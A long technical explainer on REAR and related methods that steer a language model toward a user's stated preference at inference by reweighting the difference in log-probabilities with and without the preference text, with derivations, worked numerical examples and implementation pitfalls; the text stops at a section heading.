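# Splitting a language model's reward into relevance and preference terms to steer it at inference

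## What is being split, and why reweight it

Preference steering at inference is a family of methods for fitting a language model's responses to what a particular user wants without changing the model. Inference is the stage when a finished model generates text, after its developers have adjusted its parameters in training. The methods use probabilities that the model already computes. They compare the probability of a response when the prompt includes the user's preference with its probability when the prompt leaves the preference out, and treat the difference as a measure of how well the response fits the preference. They then give that difference more or less weight.

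A user asks how to make studying maths enjoyable and adds that they dislike learning through games. The model recommends an app that awards points and badges for each exercise. This would be a reasonable answer for most people, but it doesn't suit this user. Working through problems with friends would be a better suggestion, and the same model may well generate it on another try. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this example in *REAR* to introduce their "realignment reward", a score that ranks the suggestion to study with friends above the app.

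*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) measures this failure with PrefEval, a benchmark of 3,000 pairs of a preference and a question. Each question is written so that a generic answer would probably violate the preference, as when a user who dislikes jazz asks for travel tips for New Orleans. Accuracy started at roughly 80% and fell below 30% once five turns of unrelated conversation separated the preference from the question. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the absolute figures are a poor guide to the systems of 2026, but the kinds of error are more informative. By default, most failures were generic answers that showed no sign of the preference. When the researchers added prompts to draw attention to the preference, some responses acknowledged it and then recommended something that violated it. The preference had evidently influenced those responses,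 but too weakly, and reweighting looks most promising in such cases.

### Probabilities of tokens and of whole responses

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens generated so far. A sampling procedure picks one token and appends it, and this repeats until the response ends.

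The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 make a response with probability 0.01. Such products shrink very fast, and 300 tokens at 0.5 each give about 10⁻⁹⁰. Logarithms are easier to work with because they turn the product into a sum. The log-probability of the three-token response is −0.69 − 1.61 − 2.30, or −4.6. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the response.

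The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Suppose we compute it twice for the same response, once under a prompt that contains only the question (the question-only prompt) and once under a prompt that also states the user's preference (the full prompt). The difference between the two totals is the sum of the differences at each token. In the maths example, the token "game" should lose probability when the preference text "I dislike learning through games" is added to the prompt, while the probability of "the" should hardly change.

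### Rewards, and the reward implicit in a model

In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that rates an outcome, which for a language model is a response. Developers usually get this number from a reward model, a separate model trained on human comparisons. People choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a given prompt would change nothing.

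The developers then train the language model to generate responses with high rewards. Pursued without restraint, this goes wrong. A reward model is accurate only for text like the text in its training data, and the language model can drift into odd responses that the reward model overrates, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. So developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the language model as it stood before this stage. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To estimate it, one draws responses from the model in training, takes each response's log-probability under that model minus its log-probability under the reference model, and averages. The result is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective in the standard form:

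maximise: average reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference model)

The coefficient β sets the price of drifting.

This problem has an exact solution. The best possible model takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by the exponential of the reward divided by β, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The equation also runs backwards. Given the two models' probabilities for a response y to a prompt x, one can recover the reward:

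reward(x, y) = β × [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)] + a constant that depends only on x

Here π is the trained model and π_ref the reference model. If the reference model makes two responses equally probable and the trained model makes one ten times as probable as the other, then by this formula the more probable response has a reward 2.3 × β higher. The constant does not matter when comparing responses to the same prompt. People call a language model an implicit reward function because the reward follows from the probabilities and isn't stored anywhere. Rafailov and colleagues used this relation to train on human comparisons without a separate reward model.

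REAR depends on a variant of the idea that has no reference model to subtract and uses the model's own log-probability as the reward. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that, for any model trained to predict the next token, the summed log-probability of a response equals a reward, up to a scale factor and a constant that depends only on the prompt. Their intuition is that responses occurring often in the training data become more probable and so have a higher reward.

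A reward in this sense measures what training has made probable, so it tracks quality only as far as the training text was good. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), gives the condition as training data that consist of near-optimal expert demonstrations. That is hard to believe of raw web text and more plausible for the curated examples that developers use in later stages. The app with badges would score well, probably because it is a common answer to a common question.

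### The score and its weight

Applying the same model to two prompts yields two such rewards, one for fit to the question alone and one for fit to the question and the preference together. Subtracting the first from the second leaves the part due to the preference (the formal argument is short, but it has assumptions of its own). The lay summary of *REAR* describes the two parts as "how well it answers the question" and "how well it respects the preference". The score is the first part plus λ times the second:

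S(y) = log π(y | q) + λ × [log π(y | q, p) − log π(y | q)]

In this formula, y is the response, q is the question, and p is the preference text. The first term is the relevance term, the bracket is the preference term, and λ is the preference weight. The preference term is positive when the preference text makes the response more probable and negative when it makes the response less probable.

For example, suppose the gamified app has a log-probability of −40 under the question-only prompt and −42 under the full prompt, so its preference term is −2. Suppose the study group has −45 and −44, so its preference term is +1.

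| λ | Gamified app | Study group | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −40 | −45 | app |
| 1 | −42 | −44 | app |
| 2 | −44 | −43 | study group |

The preference text moved both responses' scores in the right direction, but not far enough to overcome the app's lead of 5 on the question alone. The order changes only when λ exceeds 5/3.

At λ = 0 the preference term drops out, and the ranking is the same as if the user had never mentioned games. (Zhang, Wang and colleagues define λ as greater than zero, so this is a limiting case of their formula.) At λ = 1 the two question-only quantities cancel, leaving the ordinary log-probability under the full prompt, so the model keeps its existing balance between question and preference. Values above 1 amplify the preference, and values between 0 and 1 damp it. In the derivation, λ is the weight on the preference at inference divided by the weight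 the model acquired in training. A λ of 2 therefore doubles the model's existing weight on the preference, which nobody observes directly and which may differ between models.

Papers differ in what they define as λ = 0. *Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) applies the same contrast to each token but measures λ from the ordinary output, so its λ = 0 corresponds to λ = 1 in REAR, and its λ = −1 removes the preference altogether.

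The simplest use of the score is best-of-N sampling, in which the model generates N responses to the full prompt and a program returns the one with the highest score. If all N responses recommend games, no value of λ will make the program return one that doesn't.

Almost all the models that researchers steer this way are instruction-tuned, meaning that after the initial training on large amounts of text, their developers trained them further to follow instructions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues use models such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they describe in an appendix as "post-trained, instruction-following", although they also write of a "pretrained" or "base" model, terms that elsewhere often mean a model without that further training. One exception is the raw Llama-2-7B, which He and colleagues tested alongside its chat version. Instruction tuning matters because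 the preference term can only amplify a reaction the model already has. A model that treats "I dislike learning through games" as a topic to continue, rather than a constraint on the answer, may make talk of games more probable, and a larger λ would then strengthen that effect.

Several methods before REAR (June 2026, International Conference on Machine Learning) also contrasted a prompt that includes the preference with one that omits it. Gao, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Alignment*, used this contrast to shift a model's output probabilities in a single step. *Context Steering* followed in the same year with an adjustable weight, and Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, replaced the single shift with repeated optimisation at every token. All three change which token comes next, whereas REAR scores complete or partial responses without changing how the model generates them.

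### Compared with retraining and with prompting

The usual argument for these methods is that retraining a model for each user costs too much. Zhang, Bai and colleagues add that preferences change with culture, situation and time, so a developer would have to keep collecting data and retraining. As He and colleagues point out, fine-tuning also fixes the strength of the personalisation, which is then difficult to adjust for another person or purpose.

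These are good arguments against training one model per user, but training a single model to follow preferences in general is a more serious alternative to reweighting. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 80% of PrefEval's topics. On the remaining topics, it followed preferences better than it had with the best of their other methods, which retrieved relevant earlier parts of the conversation and added them to the prompt. Reweighting still has the advantages that it needs no training data and that the weight can differ from one request to the next. However, it requires access to the model's log-probabilities, which rules out any commercial service that does not return them.

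Reweighting starts from a prompt that contains the preference, which corresponds to λ = 1. When that prompt fails, the easiest remedy is a better prompt, and adding a reminder is probably worth trying before reweighting. Zhao and colleagues added one sentence reminding the model to consider the user's earlier preference. On restaurant questions asked ten turns after the preference, this raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro from 7% to 91%, and that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 7% to 45%.

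Prompting has two drawbacks that a reminder does not remove. First, in the same experiments, prompts that stressed the preference led to more responses that invented preferences the user had never expressed, and to more unhelpful responses, including refusals to answer for lack of context. Second, wording has no scale, so although "I really dislike games" is presumably stronger than "I dislike games", nobody can say by how much, or what phrase would be twice as strong. λ is a number that can be adjusted without changing the user's words, and raising it always shifts the comparison between two candidate responses toward the one with the larger preference term.

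## Deriving the two terms from the model's own probabilities

Zhang and colleagues derive the score S(y) from reinforcement learning. One could try the score without this theory, by measuring how far the preference text moves a response's log-probability and multiplying by λ, but the derivation settles practical questions such as which responses the score can fairly compare and what λ is a multiple of. It combines two older ideas. *Generalist Reward Models*, whose first author, Yi-Chen Li, is also an author of REAR, treats a model's log-probability as a reward. Residual Q-learning, which REAR co-authors Chenran Li and Masayoshi Tomizuka helped develop, is a way to add a requirement to a trained system whose own reward is unknown.

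### From the training objective to an implied reward

The derivation treats generation as a series of decisions. The state s is the question followed by the tokens generated so far. The action a is the next token, and the new state s' is s with a appended. Each token has a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 can make later tokens count for less. Zhang and colleagues set γ to 1 in their experiments, so all tokens count equally.

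Training maximises the expected total reward minus the KL penalty, here applied at every token t:

maximise: expected sum over t of γᵗ × [r(s_t, a_t) − β × KL(π(· | s_t) ‖ π_ref(· | s_t))]

The first step is to break up the difference of log-probabilities inside the KL penalty and move the reference model's part into the reward:

r0(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a | s)

The rest of the penalty is −β log π(a | s). Averaged over the model's own choices, this equals β times the entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens. The objective is now to maximise r0 plus β times the entropy, which is called maximum-entropy or entropy-regularised reinforcement learning. This is Proposition 2.1 of REAR. The reference model no longer appears in the penalty, but it remains in r0, which combines the training reward with likelihood under the reference model.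 This mixture will matter when we ask whether r0 should be called relevance.

The second step finds the model that solves the new problem. Let V(s), the value of a state, be the highest total of reward and entropy bonus that a model can expect from s onward. Let Q(s, a) be the corresponding total for choosing token a first and continuing in the best way after that:

Q(s, a) = r0(s, a) + γV(s')

The reward favours putting all the probability on the token with the highest Q, and the entropy bonus favours spreading it out. The best compromise (Proposition 2.2) is

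π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β)

Since the probabilities sum to one, V(s) equals β times the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s, a) / β) over all tokens. For example, suppose β is 1 and two tokens could end the response, with Q values of 2 and 1. Then V is 2.31, and the probabilities are exp(−0.31) and exp(−1.31), or 0.73 and 0.27.

Taking logarithms and replacing Q by its definition gives the equation on which everything else rests:

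r0(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + V(s) − γV(s')

One can now work back from a model's probabilities to a reward. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li and colleagues derive the same equation without requiring the model to have had any reinforcement learning. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token and converts the logits into probabilities. Next-token training adjusts the logits to make the training text as probable as possible. One version of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of expert behaviour, maximises the same quantity with Q in place of the logits. So the logits of any model trained in this way qualify as Q-values, and the equation follows. This is useful because developers train instruction-tuned models in several stages, some of which involve no reward.

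### Subtracting one prompt from the other

The third step applies the equation twice to the same model. Under the question-only prompt it gives r0(s, a), which Zhang and colleagues call the question-related reward. With the preference text p in the prompt it gives a second reward:

r(s, p, a) = β log π(a | s, p) + V(s, p) − γV(s', p)

They write this second reward as r0 + α × r_p. Here r_p is a preference-related reward, and α is the weight that the model's training has given to it. Subtracting r0 and dividing by α leaves

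r_p = (β/α) × log [π(a | s, p) / π(a | s)] + (1/α) × [ΔV(s) − γΔV(s')]

where ΔV(s) is V(s, p) − V(s). The logarithm is the preference term for a single token. The remaining part records how the preference text changes the value of the state before and after the token. Proposition 3.1 states that a reward r_p of this kind exists.

The subtraction assumes that β is the same under both prompts. This is natural for a model straight after a single reinforcement-learning run, which uses one β for all prompts. If the effective β differed between the prompts, the two log-probabilities would be on different scales, and their difference would combine the effect of the preference with the change in scale.

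The fourth step replaces the built-in weight α by a weight of the user's choosing, α̂. Writing λ for α̂/α and collecting terms gives Lemma 3.2:

r_REAR = (1 − λ)β log π(a | s) + λβ log π(a | s, p) + Z(s) − γZ(s')

Z(s) stands for (1 − λ)V(s) + λV(s, p), a blend of the two values. The two weights now appear only through their ratio.

Reweighting a reward that nobody can observe has a precedent in robotics and control. *Residual Q-Learning* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2023) starts with a policy (a rule for choosing actions) trained to imitate demonstrations, and aims to make it meet an extra requirement without losing what it has learned. The new reward is ω × r + r_R, where r is the unknown reward behind the demonstrations, r_R is the added reward, and ω sets the balance. The policy's log-probability can replace r because the unknown values cancel out of the learning rule. The one remaining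 unknown, the original policy's counterpart of β, appears only multiplied by ω, so the paper treats the product as a single number to tune. λ absorbs α in much the same way.

In residual Q-learning, an engineer writes the second reward, r_R, so anyone can check whether it expresses the requirement. REAR's counterpart, the preference-related reward, comes from the same model as everything else and has no outside definition to compare it with.

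### Summing over the response

Z depends on values that the probabilities don't reveal, so nobody can compute r_REAR for a single token from the two log-probabilities alone. Over a complete response the problem disappears. With γ at 1 and a response of three tokens, the Z terms add up to

(Z₀ − Z₁) + (Z₁ − Z₂) + (Z₂ − Z₃) = Z₀ − Z₃

Every intermediate term enters once with a plus and once with a minus. After the response ends there is nothing left to earn, so Z₃ is zero. Z₀ depends on the question, the preference text and λ, all of which are the same for every candidate. (An unfinished response still carries a leftover value term, which complicates tree search.)

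The net change in Z depends only on the start and end points, just as a climber's net change in altitude does. Reinforcement-learning researchers call such a function a potential, and adding its differences to a reward is potential-based reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that this never changes which behaviour is optimal, as *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) recounts. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives the version for entropy-regularised problems, where the potential shifts the scores of all actions in a state by the same amount and so leaves their probabilities unchanged.

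Dropping Z₀, and dividing by β because it is positive and common to all the candidates, leaves the REAR score:

S(y) = (1 − λ) log π(y | q) + λ log π(y | q, p)

Multiplying out and regrouping turns this into the earlier form:

S(y) = log π(y | q) + λ × [log π(y | q, p) − log π(y | q)]

The two versions give the same score, though the first can look alarming in code. At λ = 20, the value Zhang and colleagues use for most of their experiments, its coefficient on log π(y | q) is −19, which can be misread as penalizing responses for answering the question. In the maths example, the gamified app had log-probabilities of −40 under the question-only prompt and −42 under the full prompt. The first version gives −19 × (−40) + 20 × (−42) = −80, and the second gives −40 + 20 × (−2) = −80. For the study group, both give −25.

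A higher probability under the question-only prompt can raise or lower a response's score, depending on what is held fixed. If two responses have equal preference terms and one has a log-probability higher by 1 under the question-only prompt, its log-probability is also higher by 1 under the full prompt. Its score is then higher by 1, because relevance has a weight of one. If two responses are instead equally probable under the full prompt, the preference text added less to the probability of the one that was already more probable without it. That response has the smaller preference term and, at any λ above 1, the lower score. The coefficient of −19 describes this second case.

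### The preference term as evidence about the user

The preference term also has a meaning that owes nothing to reinforcement learning. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

log π(y | q, p) − log π(y | q) = log P(p | q, y) − log P(p | q)

The right-hand side is the change in the probability of the preference after seeing the response. This preference term is positive if someone who has read the question would think the user more likely to have stated the preference after also reading the response. The term is the pointwise mutual information between the response and the preference, given the question.

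Suppose that one in ten people who ask how to enjoy studying maths dislike learning through games. The study group's preference term of +1 multiplies that probability by e, or about 2.7, and raises it to 27%. The app's −2 divides it by about 7.4 and lowers it to 1.4%. Under this reading, the preference term can't exceed the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3, because a larger value would raise the probability above one.

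Jiwei Li, Michel Galley and colleagues used the same quantity for dialogue in 2016. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, they scored replies by their mutual information with the user's message in order to avoid bland ones. "I don't know" is fairly probable after almost any message, so a system that selects replies only by probability produces it too often. Subtracting the reply's general probability removes that advantage. The subtraction in the preference term likewise removes the advantage of answers that would suit anybody.

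Bayes' rule, however, applies to a single joint distribution over questions, preferences and responses, which a language model does not necessarily have. The model computes π(y | q) and π(y | q, p) in separate passes. The rule requires the first to equal the average of the second over all the preferences users might have, weighted by how common they are, but training does not enforce this. It is particularly doubtful for instruction-tuned models, which tend to give a generic answer when they receive no preference, rather than a random pick among the personalised ones. A practitioner can roughly gauge the mismatch by computing the right-hand side directly, as the log-probability of the preference text after the question and response minus its log-probability after the question alone. If the two sides differ greatly, the preference term can still be used, but it no longer has a Bayesian interpretation.

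Even with a perfectly consistent model, a response can have a large preference term without satisfying the preference, because the term measures only how strongly the response is evidence of that preference. A response that opens with "Since you dislike games" is very improbable if nobody has mentioned games, so its preference term might be +20. This is far above the ceiling of 2.3 because the response is evidence that the user *stated* the preference, which is much rarer than holding it. The same response could still go on to recommend an app with badges, which is exactly the type of error Zhao and colleagues found in PrefEval.

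### How much the derivation establishes

The proof of Proposition 3.1 defines the preference-related reward as the scaled difference between the two implied rewards, so the proposition would be true of any two probability distributions. It therefore doesn't show that the model contains two separate rewards. If the preference text were replaced with an unrelated text, such as a recipe, the same algebra would yield a recipe-related reward. A model that responded to "I dislike learning through games" by recommending more games would also have a preference-related reward that favours games.

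The assumption that the model is optimal for its reward is equally undemanding, because any distribution is optimal for some reward. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the complete list of rewards that a given model maximises. In the notation used here, and for text, they are

β log π(a | s) + f(s) − γf(s')

where f can be practically any function of the state. This is the implied-reward equation with f in place of V, so the probabilities leave V entirely open. In the example with two final tokens, rewards of 2 and 1 produce probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do rewards of 102 and 101. Li and colleagues accept the consequence in *Generalist Reward Models*: even someone who knew an expert's behaviour perfectly could not recover the reward behind it.

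This second point is less serious than it looks, because the freedom in f is a potential, and potentials cancel over a complete response. Two different choices of f give different rewards for nearly every token, but they give the same ranking of any two finished responses to the same prompt, because the total rewards differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on the response. Best-of-N sampling needs only the ranking. I think this is the best defence of the derivation, and it answers the objection that the rewards are not unique.

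Li and colleagues also try to guarantee that the ranking is good. They assume that an expert with an unknown true reward produced the training text, and compare the probability of preferring one response to another under the true reward with the same probability under the model's implied reward. The two probabilities differ by at most βHε/2, where H is the length of the response in tokens and ε is the largest gap at any token between the expert's log-probability and the model's. If β is 1, the response has 300 tokens and the gap is 0.1, the bound is 15, although two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The bound is therefore uninformative for responses of ordinary length unless the model's log-probabilities are much closer to the expert's.

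The built-in weight α can't be measured separately either. Because r_p is the difference divided by α, doubling α halves r_p and leaves every observable quantity unchanged. This also means there is no common scale for comparing λ between models. Zhang and colleagues argue that λ is more than a free parameter of generation because it is a ratio of two preference strengths, but nobody can measure the strength in the denominator.

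The split exists by construction, but whether "preference" and "relevance" are good names for its parts is an empirical question. Some encouraging evidence exists for the preference term. Li and colleagues tested the implied reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a dataset with separate preferences for four professional domains (academy, business, literature and art, and entertainment). They scored each pair of responses four times, each time with a system prompt for a different domain, and counted how often the preferred response got the higher reward. The reward ranked 77% of the academic pairs correctly with the academic prompt, but only 32% with the literary prompt. In all four domains, accuracy was highest with the domain's own prompt, although on the business pairs the margin over the academic prompt was only two points.

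In this experiment the responses stayed the same and only the prompt changed, so the differences in ranking must come from the effect that the preference term measures. The implied reward did less well with individual preferences. On Multifaceted Bench, where each example has its own user's preferences, it picked the right response 59% of the time on average, which isn't a strong signal but is better than the 57% reached by the best of three methods that asked the same model to act as a judge. Both results use the ordinary log-probability under the full prompt, or λ = 1. Tests of REAR itself give more direct support, because raising λ improved scores for following the preference and lowered scores for helpfulness.

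### Whether likelihood is relevance

The relevance term is less accurately named, because r0 includes the reference model's log-probability, so a response scores higher partly for being ordinary text.

Length distorts the relevance term. Each token's log-probability is at most zero, so every extra token tends to lower the total. At an average of −0.5 per token, a 300-token response has a relevance term of −150 and a 100-token response has −50, even if the longer one is better. Having several natural wordings also lowers the term. If an idea can be expressed in ten equally natural ways, each gets about a tenth of the idea's probability, so each scores about 2.3 lower than an equally likely idea with only one natural wording. Both problems affect the preference term less. An unusual phrase is improbable under both prompts, so most of its effect cancels in the subtraction, and a token unrelated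 to the preference adds roughly zero.

Likelihood tracks quality better in some domains than in others. Li and colleagues tested the implied reward of the same Qwen model on RM-Bench, which checks whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. Its average accuracy was 70.2%, against 70.1% for the best of four models trained as reward models. It reached 91% on safety and 85% on chat, but only 57% on mathematics and 53% on code, where guessing would give 50%. I would therefore trust the relevance term to tell a reasonable conversational answer from a poor one, but not a correct program from a plausible wrong one.

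A stricter definition of relevance would measure how much the prompt contributes to a response's score. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) make this kind of split for trained reward models, having noticed that such models can neglect the prompt. When they took the training pairs of one strong reward model and swapped the prompts for others chosen at random, the score gaps between preferred and rejected responses stayed centred on their original values, evidently because much of the score depended on the response alone.

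They divide the score into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the response, and a prompt-related part, which depends on both the prompt and the response. Many pairs of numbers would add up to the same score, so they need a rule for choosing one. They first require that the prompt-related part contain no information about which response the reward model would prefer regardless of the prompt. This condition is too weak, because a prompt-related part that always favoured the first response infinitely strongly would satisfy it, since a choice that never varies contains no information. So they also require the prompt-related part to be as informative as possible.

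The reward is split so that the prompt-related part, averaged over all the prompts that might have led to a given pair of responses, favours each response with a probability of one half. For example, if there are three such prompts, all equally likely, and the reward model scores the first response above the second by 3, 2 and 1 under them, the prompt-free gap is 2 and the prompt-related gaps are 1, 0 and −1. The third prompt therefore favours the second response, even though the reward model prefers the first under all three. In training, Mao and colleagues prioritise pairs with a small prompt-free gap so that the reward model learns to use the prompt.

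This split is a convention as well, and it depends on which prompts one averages over. But it exposes something that REAR's two terms leave together. One could break the relevance term down further:

log π(y | q) = log π(y) + [log π(y | q) − log π(y)]

π(y) is the probability of the response without the question. The bracket has the same form as the preference term, with the question in place of the preference text, and is closer to what most people would mean by relevance. The remaining term, log π(y), is higher for shorter and more conventional responses. Zhang and colleagues don't separate the two, so a short, conventional response with little connection to the question could have a high relevance term. This probably does limited harm in best-of-N sampling, because the model generates every candidate in answer to the question and few will be off topic. The bias toward short, conventional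 answers remains, and it has the most influence when λ is small.

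## Scoring responses and choosing among them

Best-of-N sampling with the REAR score takes six steps.

1. Write the preference text, or copy it from what the user has said.
2. Build the full prompt and the question-only prompt.
3. Sample N responses from the full prompt. Save each response's tokens and their log-probabilities, which the model computes anyway as it generates.
4. Append each response's tokens to the question-only prompt and run the model over the result once, without generating anything, to get the log-probabilities of the same tokens under that prompt.
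5. Add up each set of log-probabilities over the response, and combine the two totals: S(y) = (1 − λ) × question-only total + λ × full total.
6. Return the response with the highest score.

Step 4 is the only additional work for the model. It takes little time compared with step 3, because a model can process all the tokens of a known text in parallel but has to generate a new text one token at a time.

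### Building the two prompts

The preference term includes every effect of changing the prompt, so the two prompts should differ only in whether they contain the preference. This is easy when the preference is in a separate message. In an experiment with questions about images, Zhang and colleagues put the preference text in the system prompt, the opening message that developers use for standing instructions, and left the question in the user's message. It is harder when a user asks "How can I enjoy studying maths without games?", because someone has to separate the preference from the question, by hand or with another model. In a longer conversation, the model may have acknowledged the preference in an earlier reply. That reply must also be removed from the question-only prompt, or the prompt will still reveal the preference and the preference term will shrink toward zero.

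A chat template turns the list of messages into a single text, with special markers where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Some templates insert a default system message when the caller supplies none, so deleting a system prompt that held the preference may replace it with the default. To avoid this, the caller can give both prompts the same explicit system message and add the preference text to only one of them.

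Templates can also go wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models* reports several days lost to two faults involving the Llama 3 template. In one, the template added a start-of-text marker, and the inference engine vLLM (software that runs a trained model) added a second. Accuracy collapsed, although the output still looked mostly coherent. If a fault like this affects only one of REAR's two passes, its effect ends up in the preference term.

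### Scoring the same tokens twice

The two passes must score the same tokens, and saving only a response's text doesn't guarantee this. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* gives the example of the word "HAVING". A model might generate it as H + AVING, while the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, splits it into HAV + ING. Suppose H + AVING has a log-probability of −9 under the question-only prompt and HAV + ING has −4. Tokenizing the saved text again for step 4 then makes the question-only total 5 too high. At λ = 20 this total has a coefficient of −19, so the error lowers the response's score by 95.

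The remedy is to save the response's token IDs, the numbers that identify its tokens, and append them to the question-only prompt. vLLM's server has returned these IDs on request since version 0.10.2. Passing the response back through the chat template as a finished message can also change its tokens. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) describes how templates rewrite such messages, for example by adding spaces inside the model's calls to external tools or changing the line breaks around its reasoning. Qwen3 stops generating at an end-of-turn marker, but its template adds a line break after that marker. The template should therefore produce only the prompt, up to the marker that opens the model's turn, and the saved tokens should follow unchanged.

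Both totals should include the end-of-turn token, because the leftover value term is zero only once the response has ended, and because the probability of stopping is part of the probability of the whole response. By default, the inference engine SGLang trims this token from the text it returns, which is another reason to work with tokens rather than text.

Step 4 also requires log-probabilities for text that the caller supplies, which some hosted models don't provide. OpenAI's chat interface returns log-probabilities only for output tokens, and Microsoft says that OpenAI's public interface does not return token IDs. Users of the chat interface can therefore compute the full total, which is the score at λ = 1, but not the question-only total that any other λ requires. Some hosted services, such as Weights & Biases, have an option to return log-probabilities for the prompt.

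Practitioners who run a model themselves have more options. vLLM has a setting called prompt_logprobs, which the forum thread *What is the purpose of prompt logprobs?* recommends for scoring text without generating any, and NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs* documents a setting of the same name. SGLang returns log-probabilities only for newly generated tokens by default, so the caller has to specify the prompt position to start from. One prompt is longer than the other, so the response starts at a different position in each pass, and it is easy to be off by one. Each pass should return exactly one value per response token.

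Both passes should run in the same engine. Yao, Liu and colleagues compared vLLM with a training framework and found that the two could compute very different probabilities for the same token, even with identical parameters. For some tokens, one gave a probability of 1 and the other 0.

You can catch most of these faults by running step 4 with the full prompt instead of the question-only prompt and comparing the result with the log-probabilities saved during generation. The two should agree closely, and a large gap means that the tokens, positions or markers differ. This check would miss a stray system message in the question-only prompt, so printing and comparing both finished prompts is also worthwhile.

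### REAR's settings

Zhang and colleagues sample 16 responses per question, at a temperature of 1.0 and with a limit of 2,048 tokens. Temperature controls how strongly the sampler favours probable tokens: at 1.0 it uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and near zero it almost always picks the most probable token. They set the discount factor γ to 1 and, in most experiments, λ to 20. A later section discusses how to choose λ.

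The score is a plain sum over the tokens, and Zhang and colleagues don't mention dividing it by length. *REAR* reports using SGLang's programming interface to obtain log-probabilities. According to *SGLang Frontend Language, Structured Generation & Engine Integration*, that interface's function for choosing among fixed options normalises by token length by default. Anyone who used this function for step 6 would get a different ranking from REAR's.

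By default, SGLang also stops after 128 new tokens and takes its sampling settings from a file supplied with the model. Anyone reproducing REAR has to override both.

A sampling temperature of 1.0 helps to produce varied candidates to choose from, but it doesn't suit every model. Hugging Face used 0.8 in its maths experiments with small Llama models because, at 1.0, Chinese characters appeared midway through solutions. The sampling temperature doesn't have to affect the score. Yao and colleagues note that vLLM doesn't directly return the adjusted probabilities it samples from, but REAR doesn't need them because its formula uses the model's unadjusted probabilities.

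### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and the same user as before, who dislikes learning maths through games. Of the three candidate responses, A recommends a gamified app, B recommends study groups and projects, and C is a long reply that mostly restates the user's dislike of games.

| | Question-only total | Full total | Preference term | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 10 | λ = 20 |
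|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −40 | −46 | −6 | −40 | −46 | −58 | −100 | −160 |
| B | −48 | −43 | +5 | −48 | −43 | −33 | 2 | 52 |
| C | −90 | −78 | +12 | −90 | −78 | −54 | 30 | 150 |
| Highest score | | | | A | B | B | C | C |

Once λ exceeds 1, S(y) is no longer the logarithm of a probability and can take any value, so the positive scores are valid.

Each candidate's score is linear in λ. It equals the question-only total at λ = 0 and changes by the preference term for each unit of λ. A starts 8 points above B, but B gains 11 points on A per unit, so B overtakes A at λ = 8/11, or about 0.73. C starts 42 points below B and gains 7 points on it per unit, so C overtakes B at λ = 6. A therefore scores highest when λ is below about 0.73, B between about 0.73 and 6, and C above 6.

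C's preference term is larger than B's because C restates the dislike, like the reply that opened with "Since you dislike games", not because it follows the preference better. At λ = 20, one point of preference term offsets 20 points of relevance, so a lead of 2.1 points in the preference term is enough to offset C's 42-point deficit in relevance. The ranking at λ = 20 therefore depends almost entirely on the preference term.

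Because the scores are straight lines in λ, each new winner in any pool has a higher preference term and a lower relevance term than the one before as λ rises, and a candidate that is worse than another on both terms never wins. Neither term depends on λ, so a practitioner who saves both can try any number of weights on the same responses without running the model again. The saved terms also give the exact values of λ at which the choice changes and the response that wins after each change.

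At λ = 1 the program returns B, the most probable of the three responses under the full prompt. Zhang and colleagues describe λ = 1 as equivalent to direct inference from the model. That is true of the reward but not quite of this procedure, because ordinary sampling draws each response in proportion to its probability, while best-of-N at λ = 1 always returns the most probable response in the pool. The proper baseline for the reweighting is therefore best-of-N at λ = 1 on the same pool, since a comparison with a single ordinary response would also include the effect of selection.

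### How the candidate pool limits the harm

The program can return C, or a response like it, only if the model generates one. Suppose a fraction p of the model's responses to the full prompt are of some bad type. The chance that 16 samples include at least one is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶, which is never more than 16p. If one response in a thousand is bad, the chance is 1.6%. For one in a hundred it is 15%, and for one in twenty it is 56%. The program cannot return a bad response more often than this chance, whatever the value of λ.

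This protects well against garbled text, which instruction-tuned models rarely generate in answer to an ordinary question. It protects less well against replies like C. The log-probability of −78 is for C's exact words, but a great many other wordings would amount to the same reply, and together they might make up several per cent of what the model generates.

The same arithmetic limits how much scoring can help. If only one response in a hundred suggests something like study groups, 85% of pools of 16 contain no such suggestion, and scoring can only select from the other responses. Sampling more responses makes both good and bad ones more likely to appear (a later section covers problems with large N). Improving the full prompt could make the model generate suitable responses more often, which changing λ cannot do.

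### How much the wording matters

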